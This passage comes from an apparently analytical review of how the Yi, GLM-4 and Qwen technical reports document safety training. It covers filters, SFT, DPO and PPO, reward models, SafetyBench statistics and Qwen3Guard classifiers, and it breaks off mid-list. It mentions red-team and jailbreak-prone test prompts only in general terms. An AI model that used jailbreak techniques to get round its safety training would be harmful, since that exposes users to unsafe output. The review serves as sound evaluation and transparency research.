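### No sign of preference training in the released chat models

The report's infrastructure chapter mentions both DPO and PPO. 01.AI built software that could run several models in one training job, and Young and colleagues use DPO to illustrate how it saves time. They also mention a reward model when describing which software the system supports. A reader could easily conclude from this that the released chat models went through preference training.

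However, the fine-tuning chapter describes only SFT, and 01.AI has said separately that it trained the released chat models only with SFT. The references to DPO and PPO therefore describe what the software could do rather than how 01.AI trained these models.

Yi had no training stage after SFT, so an outsider reproducing it needs no preference pairs, reward model or KL penalty. The missing safety data also matters more, because the model had to learn any refusals during SFT. The attack prompts must have been part of SFT too, so each needed a written response.

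Yi's pretrained and chat weights are both public, so an outsider can measure how SFT as a whole changed refusals, but cannot isolate how much the safety examples contributed. InternLM2's checkpoints have the same limitation for RLHF.

OSAI Index's *Yi*, an entry in a European index of open-source AI, also lists some public code for instruction tuning, but the code is of limited help for safety because any standard SFT program could do the same job. The entry lists no sources for the fine-tuning data and no datasheet, a document that describes how a dataset was made. It rates a later chat model, Yi-1.5. Its remark that the Yi report contains no information on the instruction data is too harsh, since the report gives the dataset's size and describes how 01.AI wrote and selected the dialogues.

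### The claim about attack prompts

Young and colleagues claim that the attack prompts "effectively improved the model's resilience against malicious use", but they give no measurement to support this. The report doesn't give the number of prompts, the kinds of attack or the rate of harmful responses before and after the training. The claim may well be true, since training on attacks often helps against similar ones, but an outsider can't tell how large the improvement was or whether it extended to new kinds of attack.

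01.AI built a test set for helpfulness and harmlessness, with questions of varying difficulty, but withheld the results because its own criteria and prompts might be unfair to other models. This is reasonable, but Meta raised a similar concern about its Llama 2 evaluation and still published the results with a warning. The concern also applies only to comparisons with other developers' models, so 01.AI could have compared two versions of Yi, one trained with the attack prompts and one without.

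The published results measure whether people or automatic judges prefer a model's answers, not whether those answers are safe. The 34-billion-parameter chat model won 94.08% of its comparisons with an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval and scored 1110 on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' responses. A correct refusal could count against a model on either test.

The closest thing to a safety result for Yi is a score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that Google also ran on Gemma. Yi's 34-billion-parameter chat model scored 62.4, compared with 54.0 for the largest Llama 2 chat model. Young and colleagues also plot how user preference rises as they add SFT data, but the chart does not separate safety data from the rest.

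### RAISE in the Yi-Lightning report

According to the model card *Yi 1.5 34B Chat*, 01.AI fine-tuned Yi-1.5, released in May 2024, on 3 million examples. That is at least 300 times as many as it used for Yi, so the reconstruction above does not apply to Yi-1.5.

The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (December 2024) describes a larger proprietary model and presents RAISE as four numbered components. Its account of RAISE covers more stages than the first account but is less specific about the training data.

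| Stage | Yi | Yi-Lightning |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Rules, keywords and trained classifiers | Neural network classifiers trained on "high-quality compliant datasets" |
| SFT | Datasets for the 14 concerns, and attack prompts | Unspecified evaluation and scoring |
| Preference training | None described | Rewards for safe responses and penalties for harmful ones |
| User's message | Nothing | A filter for malicious, discriminatory or hateful content |
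| Model's response | Nothing | Real-time checks for bias, legality, accuracy and other traits |

The new account leaves out the taxonomy and the attack prompts, but the rest of the training is better documented. 01.AI used 1.3 million examples in a first round of SFT and 300,000 in a second. It trained a reward model on public preference datasets and then on human judgments, using the standard pairwise loss. It then ran DPO on a fixed dataset, followed by two rounds on new responses. For each prompt in those two rounds, the model generated 16 responses, and 01.AI used the reward model's scores to select two as a preference pair.

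The report does not explain how 01.AI rewarded safe responses. The section on RAISE calls the method "reward engineering", but the section on the reward model does not mention safety. The only worked example in the reward model section is about code, which annotators rated for following instructions, correctness and style. The report gives no count of safety examples or pairs, and all its benchmarks measure general ability or answer quality.

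01.AI offered Yi-Lightning through its online platform and did not release the weights with the report. Even when the service was running, an outsider could not easily tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from the filters around it. Outsiders can no longer test the model on 01.AI's own platform, where the last day of access was 3 September 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *零一万物：大模型开放平台将逐步停止面向用户提供在线体验等相关服务* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anyone who has downloaded the older Yi weights can still use them.

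The Yi-Lightning report appears to be 01.AI's last on a foundation model of its own. In a January 2025 interview with KrASIA, *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, Lee said that some of the company's specialists in very large models had joined a joint laboratory with Alibaba, and that 01.AI would not train anything larger than Yi-Lightning. By July 2026 the company was mainly customising other developers' open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM, for businesses, according to 聯合新聞網's *李開復旗下零一萬物啟動上市前融資 力拚2027年赴港IPO*. The safety of its products now depends partly on other companies' training.

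### Scores for Yi

Yi scores 4 out of 15, two points below Gemma and four below InternLM2. A more generous scorer might give Yi a 2 on safety data for its taxonomy. Yi scores one point higher than InternLM2 on evaluation only because 01.AI mentions a harmlessness test.

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data | 1 | The report names 14 concerns and several kinds of filter, but defines none of the concerns and gives no amounts or specific sources for the safety data |
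| Reward model design | 0 | The report describes no reward model for safety, and 01.AI says it trained the released chat models only with SFT |
| Released artifacts | 1 | Outsiders can download finished weights and general fine-tuning code, but no safety data, prompts or intermediate checkpoints |
| Safety ablations | 1 | 01.AI searched over data proportions and claims a benefit from attack prompts, but published no measurements of either |
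| Evaluation protocol | 1 | 01.AI mentions an in-house test set for harmlessness, but withheld the results and did not describe the prompts, judges or scoring rule |

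## GLM-4: a public safety benchmark and a separate paper on human feedback

Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University published *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), their report on GLM-4, in June 2024. It covers several language models, but GLM-4-9B, with 9 billion parameters, is the only one in the GLM-4 series with downloadable weights. Customers use the larger models through Zhipu's online service. The report's safety section, about a page long, includes results from a public benchmark made specifically to test safety. The InternLM2 and Yi reports include no such results.

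### Filters, preference labels and red-team answers

The developers pretrained GLM-4 on about ten trillion tokens, mostly in Chinese and English. They removed blacklisted web pages and text containing sensitive keywords, and a separate quality filter removed documents with offensive language. The report does not include the keywords or the length of either list.

Before fine-tuning, Zeng and colleagues checked each training example for safety and removed any that posed a risk. They do not explain whether people or a classifier did the checking, or whether they judged the prompt or the response. If an example paired a request for bomb-making instructions with a refusal, a check on responses would keep it, but a check on prompts would remove it, along with most other examples of how to refuse. An outsider who tried to reproduce the training and guessed wrong could end up with a very different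 model.

Red teaming is the most specific part of the recipe. A red team asked GLM-4 tricky questions, and the developers collected the harmful answers. Annotators then improved these answers for further training. The report doesn't specify whether the developers used the improved answers as SFT examples or paired them with the originals as preference data. It also omits the number of questions, the kinds of attack and the guidelines for improving answers.

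For preference data, annotators scored responses on safety, factuality, relevance, helpfulness and human preference. Harmlessness was an important criterion, but Zeng and colleagues don't state how annotators weighed it against helpfulness. They write that RLHF can reduce problems with safety and with "response rejection", which probably means needless refusals. They give no figures for either.

The fine-tuning and preference data combined in-house annotation with proprietary data from third parties. The report names no suppliers and gives no volumes, so an outsider could not buy the same data or judge how much to collect. Substituting template-based or model-generated text might not work well, because Zeng and colleagues found it vital to use real human prompts instead.

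### GLM-4's results on SafetyBench

*SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. The researchers took questions from existing datasets and exams, and had ChatGPT write about 3,500 more, which they checked by hand. One question lists several ways to keep food from drying out in a microwave and asks which are safe. Each question has one correct answer, so scoring doesn't require a judge. Random guessing would score about 37%.

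The questions are public, unlike the prompts Alibaba used to test Qwen2. They measure whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial prompts, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model refuses a harmful request.

The GLM-4 report gives these percentages of correct answers:

| Category | GLM-4 (0520) | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | GPT-4 (0613) |
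|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and morality | 92.3 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 92.7 |
| Illegal activities | 91.3 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| Mental health | 93.3 | 92.7 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| Offensiveness | 86.3 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 87.7 |
| Physical health | 92.3 | 94.7 | 92.0 | 96.7 |
| Privacy and property | 88.6 | 88.7 | 89.3 | 91.3 |
| Unfairness and bias | 66.0 | 66.0 | 75.0 | 73.3 |
| Overall | 87.2 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 89.7 |

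Zeng and colleagues write that GLM-4 falls slightly behind the GPT-4 models, especially on physical health. On physical health, GLM-4 scored lower than the older GPT-4 (0613) but slightly higher than both versions of GPT-4 Turbo they tested. It trails all three GPT-4 models most on unfairness and bias, by 7 to 9 points.

The developers report using a Chinese subset of SafetyBench, but not how many questions it contained or how they prompted the models. Readers can infer both from the GPT-4 (0613) scores, which match in every category those Zhang and colleagues had published for a subset of 2,100 Chinese questions, with five worked examples in each prompt. That subset has 300 questions per category, so every category score should end in .0, .3 or .7 after rounding, and all but one of the scores in the GLM-4 report do.

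Assuming GLM-4 took the same test, it answered 1,831 questions correctly, compared with 1,838 for Claude 3 Opus and 1,884 for GPT-4 (0613). The standard error on each overall score is about 0.7 percentage points, so the seven-question gap with Claude is too small to separate the two models, but the gap with GPT-4 (0613) is probably real.

Zhipu's ChatGLM2 scored 86.8 on this subset in 2023, with only nine fewer correct answers than GLM-4. Either two generations of development added little to the model's safety knowledge, or the test is poor at detecting improvement among strong models.

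### Multiple-choice answers and free-form answers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models that choose the safe option also write safe answers. They selected 70 difficult Chinese questions, ten per category, and rewrote each as two ordinary user queries. In the constrained version of the microwave example, the user lists the same methods and asks which are good. In the open-ended version, the user asks only how to stop food from drying out. The researchers judged the safety of six models' answers by hand.

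| Model | Safe answers to open-ended queries | Safe answers to constrained queries | Correct multiple-choice answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.4% | 75.7% | 78.6% |
| Baichuan2-chat-13B | 88.6% | 64.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen-chat-7B | 81.4% | 60.0% | 54.3% |
| internlm-chat-7B-v1.1 | 78.6% | 54.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama2-Chinese-chat-13B | 78.6% | 48.6% | 44.3% |
| Baichuan-chat-13B | 75.7% | 38.6% | 22.9% |

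Multiple-choice accuracy correlated strongly with safe answers to both constrained queries (0.99) and open-ended ones (0.91). This is good evidence that the benchmark measures something relevant to free-form answers. But only six models were compared, so the 95% confidence interval for the open-ended correlation is wide, roughly 0.4 to 0.99.

The result is also weak evidence about small differences. The six models' multiple-choice scores span 56 points, while GLM-4 and the models in its table are within 3 points of one another. Even the large differences shrank in open-ended answers. Baichuan-chat-13B got fewer than a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right but answered three quarters of the open-ended queries safely.

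A more basic problem is that the experiment shows only that SafetyBench partly predicts whether a model gives safe advice, for example to someone asking about microwaves. It doesn't show whether SafetyBench predicts refusal of harmful requests, and a model that gives excellent advice could still write malware when asked.

On SafetyBench's English questions, without worked examples, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat scored 62.7, below Vicuna-13B's 67.6. In Meta's human evaluation on adversarial prompts, however, Llama 2-Chat had one of the lowest violation rates and Vicuna one of the highest. Meta's evaluation may have favoured its own model, and the two tests may have used different versions of Vicuna. Still, if SafetyBench measured refusals well, one would expect Llama 2-Chat to score higher than Vicuna.

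Later researchers also treat the two kinds of test as distinct. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls SafetyBench complementary to tests that try to provoke harmful responses. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) cites evidence that models can behave differently when choosing an option than when writing freely, and that the order of the options can affect their choice.

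### Questions missing from the Chinese subset

Many Chinese companies' online services block messages with sensitive keywords, and a question blocked by a filter doesn't measure the model's knowledge. Zhang and colleagues therefore created the Chinese subset by removing questions with highly sensitive keywords and then choosing 300 from each category. The SparkDesk service still refused so often that they could not score it in two categories.

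The subset doesn't seem much easier than the full Chinese test. With five worked examples, GPT-4 scored 89.7 on the subset and 89.0 on the full set, while Qwen-chat-7B scored 71.9 and 73.0. The two sets have different proportions of each category, so these figures don't isolate the effect of removing the sensitive questions.

The larger problem is coverage. The missing questions contain the words that make providers most cautious, and SafetyBench had already excluded political topics because the accepted answers might differ between Chinese and English contexts. GLM-4's score therefore provides no evidence of how the model handles such words or topics. It also provides no evidence of the model's safety in English, although the developers trained it to serve users in both languages.

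### Authors in common

Four of SafetyBench's ten authors, Lindong Wu, Xiao Liu, Jie Tang and Minlie Huang, also appear in the GLM-4 report's author list. Huang is SafetyBench's corresponding author. Zeng and colleagues list several benchmarks that their team developed, but not SafetyBench, so a reader would have to compare the author lists to notice the connection.

This doesn't mean that anyone tuned GLM-4 to the benchmark. SafetyBench appeared nine months before the report, and rival models did about as well on it. But people who decide which answers a benchmark counts as safe may make similar judgments when they train a model. A second benchmark from an unconnected group would have made the result more convincing.

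### The tested model and the downloadable one

GLM-4 (0520), the version in the SafetyBench table, is available only through Zhipu's online service. According to Zeng and colleagues, the developers post-trained GLM-4-9B with the same pipeline and data, so the two models probably learned similar rules about what to refuse. The report gives no safety score for GLM-4-9B, even though its chat version appears in most of the other benchmark tables.

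The smaller model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, would probably score lower on SafetyBench, which depends heavily on general knowledge. It scored 72.4 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 83.3 for GLM-4 (0520). Among the previous models, the downloadable ChatGLM2-6B also scored lower, with 73.0 on SafetyBench's full Chinese set compared with 86.8 for Zhipu's ChatGLM2 service on the subset.

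An outsider can run SafetyBench on GLM-4-9B but has no published score for that model to compare with the result. The published score is for the online model, and rechecking it would require access to the same version.

### ChatGLM-RLHF

Zeng and colleagues refer readers to separate papers for many of their techniques. The one on human feedback is *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024), published two months before the GLM-4 report. It describes experiments on two earlier models, ChatGLM-6B and ChatGLM-32B. GLM-4 appears only as a comparison in one results table. The developers say they used the technique for GLM-4, but an outsider can't assume they kept the same data or settings.

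The preference data consisted of 221,866 comparisons. Annotators considered helpfulness and safety together and chose the response that was better overall. "Safety" covered harmful or toxic content and anything that might provoke controversy. The paper doesn't state how many prompts were harmful. Its examples of suitable and unsuitable prompts include a request to plan a trip to Beijing and one for tomorrow's lottery numbers, but no dangerous requests.

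The developers trained one reward model on these overall preferences. Llama 2 had separate safety and helpfulness scores, and InternLM2 had different system prompts for different aims. ChatGLM's reward model had neither, so each annotator settled any conflict between safety and helpfulness before training began. This design is simpler to copy, but the annotators' instructions matter even more, and the paper only summarises them.

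The reward model started from the SFT model and used the standard pairwise loss plus a penalty:

penalty = r_chosen² + r_rejected²

The penalty discourages large scores. Scores of 1 and −1 have the same gap as scores of 5 and 3, but the penalty is 2 for the first pair and 34 for the second. The paper doesn't give the penalty's weight in the total loss.

Hou and colleagues also tried to stop the reward model from favouring long responses. They grouped pairs of responses by their difference in length, then balanced each group so that the better response was longer as often as it was shorter. This could help with safety, since a refusal is often much shorter than a harmful answer, but they didn't test that.

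During PPO, they compared each new response with a reference response to the same prompt:

reward = r(response) − r(reference) − β · KL

In an invented example, poems usually score about 3 and answers to harmful requests about −1. A mediocre poem might score 2.5 and a good refusal 0.5. The poem has the higher raw score, but after subtracting the typical reference scores, the poem gets −0.5 and the refusal gets 1.5, before the KL penalty.

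Another step could have weakened the safety training. The developers had the model answer each prompt several times and dropped the prompt if the rewards barely varied. This would remove harmful requests the model always refused, which is reasonable, but it could also remove ones it always answered in a similarly harmful way. The paper doesn't discuss this case or give the cutoff for dropping a prompt.

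| Part of the recipe | What the paper provides | What is missing for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Number of comparisons, average lengths and two broad criteria | Share of harmful prompts and full guidelines |
| Reward model | Starting model, loss and length balancing | Weight of the penalty and accuracy on harmful prompts |
| PPO | Learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 600 to 800 iterations and the reward formula | β, and the share of harmful prompts |
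| DPO | The loss and a way to choose pairs with the reward model | β, and the number of safety pairs |

The 32-billion-parameter reward model matched human preferences on 65% of test pairs. The test used tasks from the developers' human evaluation, which covered categories such as writing, programming and mathematics, but not safety. In that evaluation, people preferred the PPO model's response 30% of the time and the SFT model's 15%, and rated the rest as ties. Hou and colleagues claim that their method makes responses safer, but they measured only general quality.

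Their two ablations do not concern safety either. In one, they compared response lengths before and after training. In the other, they ran PPO with and without the reference reward and plotted the reward and the KL divergence. They also noticed that RLHF made the model forget some things it had learned during SFT, such as its own name, so they added next-word training on human-written examples to prevent this. The same forgetting could affect refusals, but the paper doesn't report whether they checked.

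### Safety in GLM-4.5 and GLM-5

*GLM-4.5* (2025) largely closes the gap between the tested model and the released one. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-4.5 and the smaller GLM-4.5-Air, and the report gives their SafetyBench scores as 89.9 and 87.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 each scored 90.5. GLM-4.5's weakest category was still unfairness and bias, where it scored 77.4, 11 points higher than GLM-4.

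The report describes the full set of 11,435 questions in two languages, but 48 of the 49 category scores in its table end in .0, .3 or .7. That pattern would fit 300 questions per category, which Zhipu may have used again, although a few of GLM-4.5's own figures don't quite fit. An outsider who ran the full set could therefore get a different score even if nobody had made a mistake.

The account of safety training is still brief. Annotators considered safety, along with instruction following and factual correctness, when labelling preferences for a reward model. One stage of reinforcement learning used about 5,000 prompts in 139 narrow categories, but the report doesn't state how many concerned safety. Zhipu also released Slime, its reinforcement learning software, which would help someone rerun the method with their own safety data.

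*GLM-5* (February 2026) lists three aims for general reinforcement learning: correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on specific tasks. It does not list harmlessness, though the rewards for one of these aims may have included it. Zhipu combined fixed rules with two kinds of reward model in this training, and its description names no safety rule or safety score. Zhipu has since released GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.3, according to the release dates in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026).

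### Scores for GLM-4

GLM-4 scores 5 out of 15, one point above Yi and one below Gemma. Its safety data score is borderline because the red-team examples have a known source.

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data | 1 | The report mentions filters, red-team answers and third-party data, but gives no amounts, lists, topics or rules for removing examples |
| Reward model design | 1 | The developers mention RLHF and harmlessness as a criterion for preferences, but do not describe the reward model |
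| Released artifacts | 1 | Outsiders can download finished weights for the 9-billion-parameter model, but nothing from the safety stages |
| Safety ablations | 0 | The report describes no experiment that varies a safety ingredient |
| Evaluation protocol | 2 | The benchmark is public and the report mentions the Chinese subset, but it omits the number of questions and the prompt settings, and the tested model is not the downloadable one |

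Counting *ChatGLM-RLHF* would raise the reward model score to 2, and the number of comparisons it reports might also raise the safety data score to 2. The ablation score would remain 0. The paper gives someone rebuilding GLM-4-9B a plausible method for the preference stage, but they would have to choose the harmful prompts and several settings themselves.

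## Qwen2: constitution-based data, preference training and an unreleased safety test

Alibaba released the Qwen2 models in June 2024 and published *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) in July. The models range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The report has one short paragraph on how Alibaba created safety data and about half a page on testing the models' safety. Alibaba's test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, unlike SafetyBench, which GLM-4's developers used. But Alibaba did not release the test prompts.

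The Qwen2 Technical Report mentions no filter for harmful text in the pretraining data. It states only that Alibaba used rules and its own Qwen models to remove low-quality data, leaving more than 7 trillion tokens.

### Safety data from a constitution

Alibaba based its safety data on Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022 to make a model harmless with fewer human labels. Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of principles, called a constitution. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers in light of a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model used the principles to choose the better of two responses, and these choices replaced human preference labels for harmlessness.

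Alibaba's version is simpler. The company compiled a "constitution dataset" of principles to follow and to avoid, then instructed language models to write some responses that followed the guidelines and others that did not.

As an invented example, suppose one principle is to protect other people's privacy, and a user asks how to secretly read a partner's messages. A model told to follow the principle might decline and suggest talking to the partner, while a model told to break it might explain how to install spyware. Alibaba could use the first response as an SFT example and both responses as a preference pair.

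This method needs no annotator, because the instruction determines which response is better. But the label is right only if the model followed the instruction. A model with earlier safety training may refuse to write the harmful version, which would leave two acceptable responses with one labelled as worse. Alibaba later described this problem in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), where its safety-trained chat models rarely produced unsafe text, so it used a pretrained model to write unsafe responses. Yang and colleagues don't specify which models wrote Qwen2's responses or whether anyone checked them.

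The pairs may also have been too easy to tell apart. A response written to break a rule will probably break it blatantly, and blatant examples may teach a model little about borderline requests. Llama 2's annotators instead compared responses that the chat model had written without instructions to break a rule.

The Qwen2 report omits the principles, the harmful prompts and the number of examples. The principles are the most serious omission because they contain the safety policy. Alibaba's *Model Governance* page lists six general principles, including "People-Centricity" and "Privacy Protection", but they are too broad to determine how a model should answer a particular question. The Qwen2 report also does not connect them to the constitution.

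The report also doesn't make clear how Alibaba used the responses. Yang and colleagues write that the responses served "as a reference for demonstration and preference data", which could mean that Alibaba trained on them directly or used them to guide the creation of other examples. Annotators separately ranked responses from Qwen models of several sizes, but the report doesn't state whether any of the prompts used were harmful.

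### SFT and two stages of DPO

Alibaba fine-tuned the models on more than 500,000 examples covering seven listed skills, including safety. It then ran DPO in two stages. The offline stage used a fixed set of preference pairs. In the online stage, the current model generated several responses to each prompt, and the two that a reward model rated best and worst became a new pair.

| Stage | Details in the report | Missing |
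|---|---|---|
| SFT | Two passes over the data, learning rate falling from 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁷, weight decay of 0.1, gradient clipping at 1.0 | Batch size and share of safety examples |
| Offline DPO | The method | Number of pairs, share about safety, β and learning rate |
| Online DPO | How the reward model chose each pair | Number of prompts, share that were harmful, responses per prompt, β and learning rate |

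The number of responses per prompt affects how much the online stage can teach a model about refusing. If every response to a harmful request is a refusal, pairing the best with the worst teaches only a preferred style, and if every response is harmful, the model learns to prefer one harmful answer to another. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and refuses otherwise. Two independent responses will include both a refusal and a harmful answer 18% of the time, while eight will include both 57% of the time.

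Alibaba also used the Online Merging Optimizer, which it developed to limit the "alignment tax", the loss of ability that can follow preference training. Yang and colleagues cite a separate paper on the optimizer but don't report how much ability it preserved in Qwen2, or whether it weakened the safety training.

The reward model is the least documented part of the process. The report contains none of the following:

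- its size and starting model;
- the number and source of its training pairs;
- its loss;
- its accuracy on safety or anything else;
- the way it weighed safety against helpfulness.

Since the reward model chose every pair in the online stage, it could have reinforced or undone what Qwen2 had learned from the constitution. If it preferred a detailed answer about spyware to a refusal, DPO would have trained Qwen2 to give that answer. Llama 2's rule for combining two scores and InternLM2's system prompts addressed this conflict between helpfulness and safety, at least in outline. An outsider rebuilding Qwen2 would have to choose a solution without guidance.

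### Harmful responses in four categories

Alibaba collected prompts "prone to jail-breaking", meaning that they tend to get around a model's safety training, and tested three models in several languages. The report gives these percentages of harmful responses:

| Model | Illegal behaviour | Fraud | Pornography | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 0.00 | 2.41 | 22.91 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 3.40 | 23.63 | 3.37 |
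| Mixtral-8x22B | 6.87 | 8.49 | 33.82 | 15.03 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that Qwen2 performs better than GPT-4 and significantly better than Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral. They acknowledge that Qwen2 still has much room to improve, especially on pornography, which they describe as difficult even for people to judge.

The report doesn't state the number of prompts, the languages, the results for each language, the model settings, the version of GPT-4, or who or what judged the responses. The test was meant to check whether models could give safe responses "by rejection", so refusals presumably counted as safe. It is unclear whether harmless general advice that did not refuse the request also counted as safe. The test has no harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score of zero in all four categories.

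Alibaba checked whether text from nine benchmarks appeared in Qwen2's training data, but the published results don't include the safety test. The omission matters because Alibaba both wrote the safety training data and collected the test prompts. If it drew on the same jailbreaks for both, the test would overstate how well Qwen2 resists new ones.

The four categories also leave gaps, as none is specifically about self-harm, hate speech or politics. Willison (2024) describes Leonard Lin's early outside analysis of political censorship in Qwen2's chat model, and notes that the model appeared to be very sensitive to differences in the prompt. That sensitivity makes the missing prompts and settings more of a problem.

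### How many prompts the fraud result would need

On fraud, Qwen2 gave harmful responses 2.41% of the time and GPT-4 did so 3.40% of the time, a difference of 0.99 percentage points. A simple test can show how many prompts it would take to rule out chance as the explanation. The test assumes that each model answered n separate, independent prompts. If both models had the same true rate, p, the standard error of the difference would be

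√(2p(1 − p)/n)

The average of the two rates is 2.905%, so 2p(1 − p) is about 0.0564. For significance at the 5% level, the difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × 0.0564 / 0.0099² ≈ 2,200

Each model would therefore need to answer about 2,200 fraud prompts for the observed difference to just reach significance. Alibaba would need about 4,500 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Mixtral's privacy result is much easier to distinguish from Qwen2's because the gap is 12.56 points. The same formula gives about 40 prompts, although it is only approximate for such small samples.

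In the real test, every model probably answered the same prompts. This pairing can reduce the number of prompts needed if the models tend to fail on the same ones. Using translations increases the number needed, because nine translations of one question provide less evidence than nine different questions. A model that answers the English version safely will often answer the Spanish version safely too.

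### Different results in the launch post

The launch post by Qwen, Alibaba's model team, contains details that the report omits. It gives harmful response rates in nine languages and describes the test data as "derived from Jailbreak" and translated, without specifying whether "Jailbreak" is a particular dataset. Its averages also differ from the report's.

| Category | GPT-4, launch post | Qwen2, launch post | GPT-4, report | Qwen2, report |
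|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal behaviour | 0% | 0% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Fraud | 3% | 2% | 3.40% | 2.41% |
| Pornography | 27% | 31% | 23.63% | 22.91% |
| Privacy | 3% | 2% | 3.37% | 2.47% |

Qwen2 did worse than GPT-4 on pornography in the post but slightly better in the report. A later footnote says the report takes precedence wherever results for the chat models differ, but neither document explains the change. Alibaba may have added languages or prompts.

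Qwen also ran a significance test and concluded in the post that Qwen2 was comparable to GPT-4 in safety. The report leaves out the test and claims that Qwen2 is safer, though its lead is less than one percentage point in every category.

Every percentage the post gives for Chinese and English matches a rounded fraction of 30, such as 43% for 13 out of 30, which suggests about 30 prompts per category in each language. If Alibaba used that many in all nine languages, each model answered about 270 fraud prompts, roughly an eighth of the number needed above. This is only an inference, and the test in the report may have had a larger set of prompts.

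Averages across languages can also hide large differences. On pornography, Qwen2 gave harmful responses to 63% of the English prompts but 7% of the French ones. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) found similar inconsistencies in all 39 models it tested, using about 15,000 prompts in each of five languages. For example, Llama 3.2 often gave unsafe responses about tax crime in Italian but not in the other languages.

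Outsiders have since run safety tests on Qwen2 that are easier to check. Stanford (2024) posted files from its run of SimpleSafetyTests on the 72-billion-parameter chat model, including the requests, the model's responses and statistics for each item. If Alibaba released similar files for its own test, readers could see which fraud prompts led to responses classed as harmful and judge whether they were.

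### Safety training in Qwen2.5 and Qwen3

*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says more about the reward model and less about safety data than the Qwen2 report. Alibaba doubled the SFT set to more than a million examples and described improvements in nine areas, none of which is safety. Offline DPO used about 150,000 pairs on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. Unlike its predecessor, the report does not mention constitutional feedback.

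Harmlessness appears instead in the online stage, where Alibaba replaced DPO with GRPO, an algorithm that scores several responses to each query and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Alibaba used eight responses per query. It trained the reward model on public and private queries, with preference labels from people and machines. The labelling guidelines had six criteria, including harmlessness and debiasing. The report does not state how annotators should choose between a harmless response and a helpful one, or how many queries were harmful.

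Alibaba tested its 72-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench, which InternLM had also used. Accuracy on the safety part was 92.7%, compared with 89.4% for InternLM2's largest reward model. However, Alibaba found that such scores do not accurately predict how good a model trained with the reward model will be, so anyone replacing a missing reward model cannot rely on choosing the public one with the best score. The Qwen2.5 report includes no safety test of the chat models, not even a private one like Qwen2's.

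Alibaba scored zero for Qwen 3 on both risks and mitigations in the transparency index, but its Qwen3Guard report describes safety training of a small Qwen3 model.

### Qwen3Guard

Qwen3Guard is a set of classifiers that check users' messages and models' responses. Alibaba released them in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. One version judges a complete message, and the other checks a response as the model writes it. The classifiers label text as safe, unsafe or controversial, where "controversial" means that whether the text is safe depends on the context or the policy being applied.

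The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the training data far better than the Qwen2 report does. Alibaba used more than 1.19 million samples, 27% of them in Chinese and 22% in English. It defined nine categories of harm and had language models write prompts for each from seed examples and keywords. It also paired unsafe prompts with harmless ones of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not treat a word like "make" as a warning sign. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, with a small set of human labels as a reference.

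To find controversial examples, Alibaba trained a strict and a loose classifier on half of the data, had both label the other half, and marked the examples on which they disagreed. According to the report, Alibaba trained the strict classifier with additional safe examples. But the same section also says that additional safe examples made a classifier more permissive. The descriptions of the two classifiers are probably swapped, which an outsider could check by training both.

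The headline results also depend on how Alibaba scored controversial text. For each benchmark, it counted this text as either safe or unsafe, whichever gave the better score. On English prompts, this gives the largest model an average F1 score of 90.0, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best rival. If controversial text is treated the same way on all seven benchmarks, the average is about 86 whether it counts as safe or unsafe, slightly below PolyGuard. On English responses, the largest model still leads when controversial text always counts as unsafe, averaging 83.6 compared with 79.9 for its closest rival.

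Other researchers already use Qwen3Guard as a judge. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) used the 8-billion-parameter version to count unsafe responses to 313 prompts in each of eight languages. The smallest Llama 3.2 model gave 6 unsafe responses in English and 179 in Bengali. The judge, the number of prompts and a count for each language fit in one table, and the same information would have made Qwen2's safety test much easier to interpret.

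Anyone who uses the Qwen3Guard classifiers in training also adopts their rules, as with Google's ShieldGemma. One of Qwen3Guard's categories is "Politically Sensitive Topics", which covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. On Alibaba's private test of political prompts in Chinese, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 88.6 and the best rival scored 48.3. The other classifiers may be poor at spotting such falsehoods, or their developers may have had a different policy.

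### Reinforcement learning with Qwen3Guard

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also documents safety reinforcement learning, in an experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small model that can answer directly or reason first. Alibaba tried two rewards. The first was 1 if the 4-billion-parameter classifier judged both the reasoning and the answer to be safe, and 0 otherwise. The second, called the hybrid reward, also used a score from a separate model of helpfulness, written here as h:

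- the lower of −10 and h if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe;
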